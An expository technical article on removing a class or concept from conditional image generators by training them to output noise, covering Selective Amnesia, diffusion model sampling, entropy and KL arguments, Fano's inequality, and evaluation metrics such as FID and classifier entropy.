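# Entropy maximisation for removing a concept from a generative model

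## Removing a class from a conditional image generator

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned from its training data. For an image generator, this is usually a class of object, a person, an artist's style, or a kind of content such as nudity. One way to remove an unwanted class is entropy maximisation, in which developers train the generator to produce random noise whenever someone asks for that class.

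A conditional image generator takes a condition c, the label or text prompt that tells it what to produce, and returns an image x. It draws each image at random from a probability distribution p(x|c), the probability of x given c, so two requests for "airplane" produce two different airplanes. Each condition has its own distribution.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) divides the training data into a part to forget and a part to remember. The forget class is the one the model should no longer produce, and the retained classes are all the others. After a successful removal, samples from p(x|"airplane") no longer show airplanes, while p(x|"horse") and the other conditional distributions stay the same. These two aims conflict because all classes share the same weights, so a change made for one class can affect the others.

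### Why developers edit a trained model

The obvious way to remove a class is to delete its pictures and train the model again from scratch. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat this retrained model as the gold standard that methods needing less computation try to match. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they retrained for 80,000 iterations, compared with 1,000 for their own editing method. They left out the retrained model for Stable Diffusion, a larger text-to-image model, because retraining it needed too much computation. A developer would also have to retrain for every new concept, as Heng and Soh point out, and filtering a dataset of billions of images is itself hard.

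Retraining on filtered data can fail to remove a concept completely. Stable Diffusion's makers trained version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts known to elicit inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. A developer can delete a class from CIFAR-10 exactly, since every picture has a label, but nobody has such labels for a concept scattered through billions of web images.

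Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, but anyone with the code and weights can switch it off. If the weights are changed instead, every copy of the modified model includes the change.

When Fan and colleagues prompted their retrained model for an airplane, it generated unrelated images of ordinary quality, not noise. A generator trained to output noise for the forget class therefore differs by design from a retrained model, which is the usual reference, so comparisons between the two on that class need care.

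### How a diffusion model produces an image

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a clean training image x_0 and corrupt it over T = 1,000 steps. A formula gives the corrupted image at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently from the bell curve for each pixel value. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, on a schedule fixed in advance. With this schedule, the mixture halfway through is about 0.28 times the image plus 0.96 times the noise. At the last step, the image is multiplied by less than 0.01.

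The denoiser is a neural network, written ε_θ, that receives the corrupted image, the step number and (in a conditional model) the condition, and predicts the noise. Training repeats one small exercise: pick an image and a random step, draw ε, form x_t, and adjust the weights to shrink the squared error

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

where E stands for the average over images, steps and noise draws. To tell noise from picture the network has to know what pictures look like, and, since it also sees c, what pictures of that class look like. This is where a diffusion model stores its knowledge of airplanes.

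Generation runs the process backwards:

1. Draw x_T, an image of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Feed it to the denoiser with the condition and the step number, and get a noise prediction.
3. Subtract a scaled portion of that prediction, rescale, and add a little fresh noise. The result is x_{T−1}.
4. Repeat down to x_0, leaving out the fresh noise at the last step.

Each pass computes x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) + σ_t·z, where α_t is the single-step factor, ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets the size of that noise. An airplane appears only if the predictions keep moving the image towards one over many steps, so wrong predictions for one condition are enough to ruin the images of that class.

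Most conditional diffusion models add a further device at this stage. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the denoiser makes two predictions at every step, one with the condition and one with a blank in its place. The sampler then combines them:

ε̃ = (1+w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, blank)

Suppose the conditional prediction for a pixel is 0.5 and the unconditional prediction is 0.2. With w = 2, the mixture is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, well above both, because guidance exaggerates whatever the condition adds. Gandikota and colleagues write the same rule as the unconditional prediction plus α times the difference between the two, so α = 1 + w. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that α = 0 ignores the condition, α = 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and higher values push the sample away from the unconditional prediction.

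A single network learns both the conditional and unconditional predictions because training randomly blanks out some of the labels. Ho and Salimans found that blanking 10 or 20 per cent of labels worked about equally well and 50 per cent worked worse. Stronger guidance gives cleaner, more typical images with less variety. It matters for removal that the generator makes an unconditional prediction as well as one for each label, and that the two share weights.

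### Entropy and related measures

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a finite set of outcomes,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair six-sided die has an entropy of log 6 = 1.79 nats. A loaded die that shows six half the time, and each other face one time in ten, has an entropy of 1.50 nats. The fair die has the highest entropy possible for six outcomes because they are all equally likely.

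Pixel values in most models are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, the differential entropy h(p) = −∫ p(x) · log p(x) dx. Unlike the sum, it can be negative. If a pixel's brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its differential entropy is log 1 = 0, the maximum for that range. If the brightness is uniform over a band one tenth as wide, the differential entropy drops to log 0.1 ≈ −2.30.

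The highest-entropy distribution depends on the constraint. On a bounded range, it is the uniform distribution. If the range is unbounded but the mean and covariance are fixed, it is the Gaussian. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) relies on this fact for its quality score. With variance 1, a Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42 nats and a uniform distribution has 1.24. Both kinds of noise are used as training targets.

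KL divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters: it is 0.29 nats from the loaded die to the fair one, but 0.24 in the other direction. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q, as when p is the fair die and q is a die that never shows a six. When q is uniform over n outcomes, the formula reduces to log n − H(p), which for the loaded die is 1.79 − 1.50 = 0.29. Raising a distribution's entropy is therefore the same as reducing its KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

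Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an output and its condition,

I(x; c) = Σ p(x, c) · log [p(x|c)/p(x)]

If we draw either the fair or the loaded die at random from a bag and roll it, the mutual information between the die and the face is 0.065 nats, so one roll tells us little about which die we drew. If both dice were fair, the mutual information would be zero.

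Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, define removal in these terms. For a single image, they use the term inside the average, log p(x|c) − log p(x). By Bayes' rule, lowering it lowers the probability that an ideal classifier would assign the image to c. They also show how to estimate this term from a diffusion model by summing the squared gap between the model's conditional and unconditional predictions over all noise levels, which is the same gap that guidance exaggerates.

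### Scoring an altered generator

Researchers score the retained classes and the forget class separately. For the retained classes the standard number is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel and colleagues introduced. They pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record the activations of a late layer as each image's features. Then they compare the means m and covariances C of the two sets, with the subscript r for real images:

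FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C·C_r)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with mean 1 and the right standard deviation scores 1, and a generator with the right mean and half the standard deviation scores 0.25. A lower score is better. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into photographs of faces, FID rose with each increase.

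FID depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues report 3.17 for their model against the CIFAR-10 training images and 5.24 against the test images, so FIDs from different papers are seldom comparable.

FID also merges two faults, unrealistic images and lack of variety, into one figure. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) proposed separating them, and *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras et al., 2019) introduced the version now common. Precision, or fidelity, is the share of generated images that look like real ones. Recall, or diversity, is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. To compute precision, the 2019 method draws a sphere around every real image in feature space, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour, and counts the generated images that fall inside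 at least one sphere. For recall, it swaps the real and generated images. The 2019 paper tested this on two setups of a face generator, one producing good but less varied faces and the other producing faces that were nearly all defective. Their FID was almost the same, but their precision clearly differed.

The retrained model supplies the benchmark here too. Heng and Soh trained a CIFAR-10 model on nine classes only and compared it with the original on those nine:

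| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ten classes | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 |
| Retrained, nine classes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 |

Leaving a class out of training barely hurt performance on the others, so if an edited model does much worse on the retained classes, the edit is the cause.

The usual score for the forget class is unlearning accuracy, the share of images generated for that class that a separate classifier does not assign to it. If a developer requests 500 airplane images from the edited model and the classifier labels five of them "airplane", unlearning accuracy is 99 per cent. The score counts an image as a success whether it shows something unrelated or only static.

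Heng and Soh also measure classifier entropy, which is the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities for a generated image, averaged over many images. With ten classes, its maximum is log 10 ≈ 2.30, reached when the classifier gives every label the same probability. For airplanes from their unedited CIFAR-10 model, it was 0.03. Classifier entropy differs from the entropy of the images themselves, because a generator that always returned the same picture would still score 2.30 if the classifier gave every label equal probability for that picture.

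### The idea: maximum entropy on the forget class

Entropy maximisation trains the generator to replace p(x|c) for the forget class with the most spread-out distribution available. For diffusion models, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Uncertainty*, propose maximising the entropy of the generated images, so that the model produces Gaussian noise when someone requests the forget class. Where pixel values have fixed limits, the target can be uniform noise instead, as in Selective Amnesia. For a model that writes token by token, the counterpart is an equal probability for every token. Cheng and colleagues describe other families of methods that push the model's predictions away from their old values or damp the internal activations that respond to the concept. Entropy maximisation is closer to a third family, which redirects the forget class to another concept, except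 that in entropy maximisation the replacement has no content. Training continues on ordinary images of the retained classes, so that the model still draws a horse when someone asks for one.

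## Why noise is chosen as the target

Ordinary training raises the likelihood p(x|c), which is the probability that the model assigns to a training picture x given its class c. To remove a class, researchers chose noise as the target instead of lowering the likelihood of the class's pictures, because lowering the likelihood is unstable and, in many image generators, nobody can compute it exactly. Some also argue from information theory that noise is the best possible target, but those arguments are much weaker than the practical reasons.

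### Lowering the likelihood directly

Training minimises −log p(x|c), averaged over the pictures. This average cannot fall below the entropy of the pictures, so training can settle. The reversed problem, minimising log p(x|c), has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as p(x|c) approaches zero. A model that already gives airplanes a negligible probability can therefore still improve its score by giving them less.

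*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyses reversed training, which raises the loss, in models that choose among a fixed list of outcomes, as language models do. These models compute a score for each outcome and convert the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary training the two vectors converge and the gradient shrinks to zero. In reversed training the probability moves to some wrong answer and the gradient's length approaches √2, so each step continues to change the scores. Garg and colleagues prove that as the loss goes to infinity the scores do too, and that either the last layer's weights or its gradients grow without limit.

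In practice the model breaks quickly. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that language models trained this way briefly forget a little better, then lose their general ability and write gibberish. Each step can shift the output by a constant amount, so the drift can grow linearly with the number of steps. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues saw usefulness collapse within tens of steps.

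Image generators also degrade, but more slowly. In *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, Panda, M S and colleagues (2025) negated the denoising error for the forget class, so that training increased it, and added a penalty for moving the weights. This error has no upper limit either, because a denoiser can always make a worse prediction. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one pass over the data cut the number of generated 1s by 75 per cent, with an FID of 14.43 on the other digits. After four passes, the cut was 99.55 per cent and the FID was 106.18. The fifth pass removed the remaining 1s and more than doubled the FID, to 218.83. Panda and colleagues trained only on the forget class, which probably made the damage worse because the model saw no examples of the other digits.

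A fixed target distribution q solves the stability problem. The loss becomes the average of −log p(x|c) over samples from q, which cannot fall below the entropy of q and reaches that minimum when the model reproduces q. If q is a fair six-sided die, the minimum is 1.79 nats. Photographs of frogs would also give the loss a minimum, so stability is a reason to use a fixed target but not to choose noise in particular.

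### When only a bound is available

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns a code and a condition back into an image. The likelihood of an image is an average over every code that could have produced it, and this average is too large to compute. Developers train with a lower bound instead:

log p(x|c) ≥ E[log p(x|z, c)] − KL(r(z|x, c)‖p(z))

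Here r is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z) is the distribution the model samples codes from when it generates, and E is the average over r. Diffusion models train on a similar bound, and their squared error comes from it.

Raising a lower bound on the log-likelihood is safe because the log-likelihood can't fall below it, but lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood is −100 and the bound is −105, raising the bound to −95 forces the log-likelihood up to at least −95. If training instead lowers the bound to −500, the log-likelihood may still be −100. This can happen if training makes the encoder worse, since the encoder plays no part in generation.

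Heng and Soh tried this on MNIST, training a VAE to forget "0" by lowering the bound for zeros while raising it for samples of the other digits. The VAE kept generating zeros, and the other digits became much worse. They then changed only the treatment of the forget class, training the condition "0" on uniform noise. The VAE stopped generating zeros and could still generate the other digits. They did not isolate the cause of the first failure, which could be the loose bound, the missing floor or both. Panda and colleagues did suppress digits by lowering a bound, but this reduced image quality, as described above.

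### Training on a substitute distribution

The second MNIST run worked by raising the likelihood of something else. Let p be the true distribution of forget-class images and q a substitute, which can be any other distribution. Heng and Soh justify the switch with a theorem and a corollary, both of which follow from one identity. Averaged over real forget-class images,

E[log p_new(x) − log p_old(x)] = KL(p‖p_old) − KL(p‖p_new)

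where p_old is the original model's distribution for that class and p_new is the distribution after training on q. To derive it, add and subtract log p(x) inside the average.

Theorem 1 assumes that the original model learned the data exactly, so the first KL divergence is zero. The second is never negative, so the average log-likelihood of forget-class images cannot rise. Corollary 1 also assumes that the new model fits q exactly, in which case the average log-likelihood falls by KL(p‖q). In the dice example from the introduction, p is the loaded die and q is the fair one. The average log-probability of the loaded die's rolls falls from −1.50 to −1.79, and the difference of 0.29 nats is KL(p‖q).

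No real model meets the first assumption. If the original model fitted the class badly and q were closer to p than the model was, training on q could raise the likelihood. This is not a practical concern when q is noise, because noise is so far from photographs. The theorem compares two finished models and covers only the training on q, whereas the full method also replays the retained classes and penalises changes to important weights.

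### How far uniform noise lies from real images

Heng and Soh conclude from Corollary 1 that the more q differs from p, the lower the likelihood can go. They suggest uniform noise because it is easy to sample and "intuitively far" from natural images, which are highly structured. With |X| possible images, the introduction's formula for a uniform q gives the distance:

KL(p‖q) = log|X| − H(p)

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, so log|X| is 24,576 bits. Suppose real airplane pictures have an entropy of 4 bits per value, or 12,288 bits per picture. The gap is then 24,576 − 12,288 = 12,288 bits, so a typical airplane picture becomes about 2^12,288 times less probable.

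Four bits is probably too high, which makes the estimated gap too small. The generator in *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) has an average negative log-likelihood of 2.85 bits per value on CIFAR-10. A model's average negative log-likelihood cannot be lower than the true entropy, so 2.85 is an upper estimate for these photographs. Using 2.85 instead of four, the gap is about 15,800 bits.

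Even so, some targets are farther away than uniform noise. A model that generates only frogs when prompted with "airplane" gives zero probability to every airplane picture, so KL(p‖q) is infinite. If distance were the criterion, Corollary 1 would support choosing frogs over noise.

Uniform noise is the nearest target in the worst case. It gives every image the same probability, so KL(p‖q) is at most 24,576 bits for any p. Any other q gives some image a lower probability than this, and KL(p‖q) exceeds 24,576 bits when p puts all its probability on that image.

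A larger gap in log-likelihood does not mean better forgetting either. If a model outputs noise for 999 in 1,000 "airplane" prompts and an ordinary airplane for the rest, it has removed nearly all the airplanes, but the log-likelihood has fallen by only about 10 bits. If a model always outputs the same airplane photograph, the gap is infinite because it can no longer produce any other airplane picture, but every request for an airplane still succeeds.

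The remaining reasons to use uniform noise are practical. Sampling it takes almost no compute, it does not contain the concept being removed, and the developer does not have to decide what should appear instead. Heng and Soh leave the choice of the target distribution q to the user, and they chose realistic pictures for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

### The case for Gaussian noise

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, study models that fill in the missing part of a picture. They wanted the outputs for the forget set to lie as far as possible from the true images, measured by KL divergence. They prove that infinitely many distributions lie at infinite distance from any given one, and they warn that an infinite value makes the loss unbounded and the training unstable. They therefore considered only outputs with the same mean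 and covariance as the real images. Their Lemma 1 states that, within this group, Gaussian noise is the farthest:

KL(P‖Q) ≤ KL(P‖N(0, Σ))

P is the distribution of the real images, with mean zero and covariance Σ. Q is any distribution with the same mean and covariance, and N(0, Σ) is the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Li and colleagues cite a textbook for the lemma instead of proving it.

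The lemma is false, and a case with a single variable shows it. Let P be a standard normal distribution, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The right-hand side is then the divergence of P from itself, which is zero. For Q, take the Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian and the density (1/√2)·exp(−√2·|x|). The calculation takes three steps:

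1. The average of −log Q(x) over samples from P is ½·log 2 + 2/√π ≈ 1.475 nats.
2. The entropy of P is 1.419 nats.
3. KL(P‖Q) is the difference, about 0.056 nats.

The lemma requires this number to be at most zero.

Requiring the means and covariances to match does not keep the divergence finite either, though it was meant to. For example, the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal. The uniform distribution has zero probability outside that range, but a standard normal variable falls there 8.3 per cent of the time, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite when P is the normal distribution and Q is the uniform one.

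The correct theorem is the one from the introduction, that the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance. The proof uses the KL divergence in the other direction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of x, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance, which Q shares. It follows that

KL(Q‖N) = h(N) − h(Q)

and since the left side is never negative, h(Q) cannot exceed h(N). For the Laplace distribution above, h(Q) is 1.347 nats, which is 0.072 below the Gaussian's 1.419. P does not appear anywhere in this theorem, so it cannot show that Gaussian noise lies far from the real images.

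Li and colleagues give a second reason for matching the mean and covariance, which is that doing so should make it statistically hard to tell whether an output belongs to the forget set. But two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still look very different. Gaussian noise with the covariance of photographs, for example, looks like a blurred, coloured cloud rather than a photograph.

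The correct theorem helps in choosing between kinds of noise if the comparison is fair. Spartalis and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with variance 1, at 1.42 nats per value, with the uniform noise between −1 and 1 that they attribute to Selective Amnesia, at 0.69 nats. But that uniform noise has a variance of only one third, and at equal variance the Gaussian's advantage falls from 0.73 nats to 0.18. The order reverses when the noise is stored as an image. About 32 per cent of standard Gaussian values fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and software that clips these values sets them to the darkest or brightest value. After clipping and rounding to 8 bits, Gaussian noise has an entropy of about 6.7 bits per value, compared with 8 for uniform noise.

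### The argument from Fano's inequality

Spartalis and colleagues rest their theoretical case on Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to error. Let x be a training picture and x̂ the picture that the model generates. The conditional entropy H(x|x̂) is the uncertainty about x that remains for someone who has seen x̂. In bits, the inequality they use is

P_e ≥ (H(x|x̂) − 1) / log|X|

where P_e is the probability that x̂ differs from x. They argue that pure noise contains no information about x, so it makes H(x|x̂) as large as possible and pushes up the minimum error. A generator that drew a different airplane would count as an error here, which is no use for removal. They therefore redefine x = x̂ to mean that the two pictures have the same semantic content, for example the same class.

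The inequality no longer holds with that definition. An unedited generator that has not memorised its training data draws an airplane unrelated to any particular training picture. Seeing it does not reduce the uncertainty about x, which is 12,288 bits in the example above. The formula then gives a P_e of at least (12,288 − 1)/24,576, or about 0.5. But both pictures show airplanes, so P_e is zero by the new definition.

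A valid version uses classes on both sides. Let C be one of ten equally likely classes, and suppose that someone has to guess C from the output. Then

P_e ≥ (H(C|x̂) − 1) / log 10

with the logarithm again in bits. If a model answered all ten requests with noise, the output would contain no trace of C, and H(C|x̂) would be log 10 = 3.32 bits. The inequality then guarantees that the guesser is wrong at least 70 per cent of the time. (The actual error rate is 90 per cent, since this form of the inequality is loose.)

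If the model instead answered every request with the same grey image, the output would still contain no information about C, so H(C|x̂) would still be 3.32 bits and the guarantee would still be 70 per cent. The same is true of a model that always draws a frog. The grey image has zero entropy, the frogs have the entropy of ordinary photographs, and noise has the maximum, but Fano's inequality gives the same bound for all three. The inequality is therefore a reason to make outputs uninformative about the class, and high entropy is only one way to do that. The loss that Spartalis and colleagues train with does not depend on this argument, so their experimental results have to be judged separately.

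### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

These arguments involve three kinds of uncertainty. Output entropy measures how varied the model's answers to "airplane" are. Class uncertainty, H(C|x̂), measures how unsure an ideal observer would be about the request after seeing the answer. Classifier entropy is the score from the introduction, which comes from a particular trained network.

The table compares four possible outputs for "airplane", assuming that users request ten classes equally often, that the model works normally for the other nine, that real photographs have an entropy of 4 bits per value, and that an observer can always recognise the class of a photograph.

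| Answer to "airplane" | Output entropy (bits) | Class uncertainty after seeing it (bits) | Classifier entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New airplane pictures (unedited model) | 12,288 | 0 | About 0.03 |
| Uniform noise | 24,576 | 0 | 2.30 in theory, about half that in tests |
| The same grey image every time | 0 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 2.30 |
| New frog pictures | 12,288 | 1 | Close to 0 |

Noise has the highest output entropy, but it leaves no uncertainty about the requested class, because only a request for an airplane produces it. If airplane requests produced frogs instead, a frog could come from a request for a frog or for an airplane with equal probability, which would leave one bit of uncertainty. The calculation with Fano's inequality gave a different answer for noise because it assumed that all ten requests produced it, rather than only the request for an airplane.

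Output entropy and information about the class also differ greatly in scale. An observer can learn at most 3.32 bits from a picture about which of ten classes someone requested, so a developer who wants to hide the class has at most that much to remove. Replacing photographs with uniform noise raises the output entropy by more than 12,000 bits, yet the observer can still tell which class was requested.

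Classifier entropy depends on which classifier is used. Heng and Soh expect it to approach 2.30 nats for uniform noise, since noise contains no class information. When Spartalis and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the noise from their method scored between 1.12 and 1.16 nats, and the noise from Selective Amnesia scored between 0.90 and 1.06. A classifier trained only on photographs will not necessarily divide its probabilities evenly when given noise. Fan and colleagues' method, which replaced the forget class with another class in these tests, scored below 0.09 because the classifier confidently recognised the replacement. A low score can therefore result from a successful replacement as well as from a failed removal.

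*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines removal in a way that noise cannot satisfy. It requires the distribution of outputs to be the same whether or not the prompt contains the concept. A model that produces noise for "airplane" and photographs for everything else fails this test. It would pass if it generated a random picture from the nine retained classes for "airplane".

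*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) takes the distribution of the retained data as the ideal. One of its two error measures is the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's outputs, and the other applies to the regions where forget-class images are concentrated. If users again request all ten classes equally often and a tenth of the outputs are noise, the first error is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. Replacing the noise with frogs reduces it to about 0.028, and replacing it with random pictures from the nine retained classes reduces it to zero.

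## Training a model to answer with noise: Selective Amnesia and image completion

Two early methods trained a model to produce noise in place of the concept being removed. Selective Amnesia (Heng and Soh, 2023) works on generators that take a class label or a text prompt. Li and colleagues published the other method in 2024, for models that fill in the missing part of a picture. Later papers mostly use the two as baselines, and several keep one component of a method and replace the rest.

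### The three terms of Selective Amnesia

Selective Amnesia comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a new task without losing an old one. Here the new task is to produce noise for "airplane", and the old task is to produce everything else. Training maximises a sum of three terms:

J(θ) = E_noise[log p_θ(x|c_f)] − (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)² + E_replay[log p_θ(x|c_r)]

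Here θ denotes the weights being trained, θ* the original model's weights, c_f the forget class, c_r a retained class, and λ the strength of the middle term. Heng and Soh replace both log-likelihoods with the lower bound from the previous section, and training raises that bound.

The noise term pairs the label "airplane" with pictures of uniform noise and trains on these pairs as if the pictures were photographs. In a diffusion model, the noise picture replaces the clean image x_0, and the rest of the training step stays the same. Since the pixels of x_0 are independent, the denoiser's best prediction for each pixel depends only on that pixel's value in x_t. Halfway through the schedule, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, this prediction is about 1.01 times that value. With an ideal denoiser, predictions under the label "airplane" would therefore not depend on any shapes in the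 image, and sampling would produce static.

The middle term is elastic weight consolidation, a technique from 2017. It penalises each weight's squared distance from its old value, multiplied by the weight's importance F_i. F_i is the Fisher information, which is the average, over samples from the old model, of the squared derivative of log p with respect to that weight. It is high if small changes to the weight alter the model's probabilities a lot.

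Suppose a model has one weight, the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The weight's Fisher information F is 1/s². With s = 0.1, F is 100, and moving the mean by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ. With s = 10, F is 0.01, and the same move adds only 0.00005λ. In this example the penalty divided by λ is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, so the penalty discourages weight changes that alter what the model produces and barely restricts those that have little effect on it.

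For a real network, the full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, so ten million weights would need 10^14 entries. Heng and Soh keep only the diagonal, as most users of the technique do, and so ignore cases where changes to two weights cancel or reinforce each other.

Heng and Soh added the replay term after finding that the penalty alone did not preserve the retained classes. Replay trains the model on its own pictures of those classes, so the developer does not need the original dataset. For the VAE, a frozen copy of the original model generated these pictures during training. Sampling from a diffusion model is slow, so for that model they generated 5,000 pictures in advance and also used them to compute the Fisher information.

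### Where the objective comes from

Heng and Soh derive the objective from Bayes' rule. They want weights that are probable given only the retained data D_r:

log p(θ|D_r) = log p(θ|D_f, D_r) − log p(D_f|θ) + constant

D_f is the forget-class data. The weight penalty approximates log p(θ|D_f, D_r), assuming the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on θ*. The next term would lower the likelihood of the airplanes, but Heng and Soh replaced it with the noise term because lowering a bound on the likelihood does not reliably lower the likelihood itself.

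After this replacement, the formula adds the log-likelihood of noise to log p(θ|D_f, D_r), which favours weights that fit a dataset where the label "airplane" covers both airplanes and noise. In the derivation, the penalty also preserves what the model learned about airplanes, so a large λ hinders removal. This may matter less in the diffusion experiments. If the 5,000 replay pictures showed only retained classes, as the replay term requires, the importance scores were computed only from those classes.

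The method is slow. Removing a concept took 10,000 training steps for the VAE, which was originally trained for 100,000, and 20,000 steps for the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, which was originally trained for 800,000. When Spartalis and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment, training took about 174 minutes, and computing the Fisher information took another 1,227. The Fisher information is slow to compute for diffusion models because the bound sums over every noise level for every sample.

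### Forgetting a digit and an airplane

Heng and Soh removed the digit "0" from a VAE trained on MNIST, with λ set to 100. They also removed "airplane" from two diffusion models, with λ set to 10. One was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on STL-10, which also contains photographs in ten classes. They resized the STL-10 images to 64×64 pixels. They then generated 500 pictures of the forget class with each model and ran a classifier on them.

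| Model | Probability of the forget class, before | After | Classifier entropy, before (nats) | After | Equivalent number of equally likely labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | 0.967 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 2.19 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 0.979 | 0.156 | 0.029 | 1.47 | 4.3 |
| STL-10, diffusion | 0.987 | 0.0189 | 0.042 | 1.80 | 6.0 |

The last column is e raised to the entropy, which is the number of equally likely labels that would give the same entropy. The maximum of 2.30 nats corresponds to all ten labels being equally likely.

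On MNIST the classifier is close to guessing. The results for the two diffusion models are harder to interpret. Heng and Soh expected the forget-class probability to approach 0.1, the value for a classifier that cannot tell the ten classes apart. It ended slightly above that on CIFAR-10 and at about a fifth of it on STL-10, so the STL-10 images gave the classifier evidence against airplanes. That is good for suppression, but it does not fit the idea of an image that favours no class.

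*Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) gives a different figure for the CIFAR-10 experiment, listing Selective Amnesia with an unlearning accuracy of 85.80 per cent. This equals 100 minus 14.2, and 0.142 is the average airplane probability that Heng and Soh report at λ = 50. The FID, precision and recall in the same row match their results at λ = 10. The row therefore seems to combine two runs and to treat an average probability as a share of images. When Spartalis and colleagues counted images, the classifier labelled 1.4 per cent of the edited model's "airplanes" as airplanes, an unlearning accuracy of 98.6 per cent.

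### Why entropy is lower on the diffusion models

The entropy may be lower because the diffusion models did not learn to produce pure noise and some trace of the airplane survived. Heng and Soh suggest this for their runs with a stronger weight penalty. On CIFAR-10, classifier entropy fell from 1.47 at λ = 10 to 1.17 at λ = 50 and 1.07 at λ = 100, which they describe as some information leaking into the pictures. This would follow from the Bayesian derivation if the penalty preserves the model's original ability to generate airplanes.

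The run with the weakest penalty, λ = 1, does not fit this account. The model had the most freedom to learn the noise, yet the classifier gave "airplane" an average probability of 0.700, with an entropy of 0.98. Heng and Soh say the pictures from λ = 1 and λ = 10 are hard to tell apart by eye. If both runs produced static for "airplane", the classifier labelled similar-looking static very differently.

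The classifier may be the main cause. For MNIST, Heng and Soh trained a small two-layer network from scratch. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they fine-tuned ResNet34, a much larger network already trained on a million photographs. Comparing the VAE with the diffusion models therefore also means comparing two classifiers. Spartalis and colleagues used ResNet34 as well, and even the Gaussian noise from their own method reached only about half the maximum entropy. Their rerun of Selective Amnesia scored 1.06 for airplanes, against the original 1.47, so the score also varies between laboratories.

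Heng and Soh sampled with classifier-free guidance at a scale of 2.0, but the noise term trains only the "airplane" prediction, not the unconditional one. So guidance would change the output of even a model that had perfectly learned to produce uniform noise for that label.

A simple control to separate these explanations would be to measure the classifier's entropy on uniform noise from a random number generator. If that entropy were about 1.5, the CIFAR-10 model would have done as well as the test allows. Heng and Soh report no such measurement, so the score of 1.47 is weak evidence that airplane information remains.

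### What later work kept and dropped

Most later changes concern the resources needed for the Fisher information and replay. Panda and colleagues argue that Selective Amnesia often produces poor images when it has only pictures of the forget class, and that the replay needed to correct this adds computation. Their method keeps a weight penalty but uses neither replay nor the noise target. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about continual learning in general, replaces the diagonal approximation with a matrix built from one number v_i per weight, where the entry for weights i and j is v_i · v_j. This matrix takes no more storage than the diagonal but includes interactions between weights.

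*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tested Selective Amnesia on text-to-image models using the same objective but a different target. The target was ordinary pictures, such as "painting" for an artist's style.

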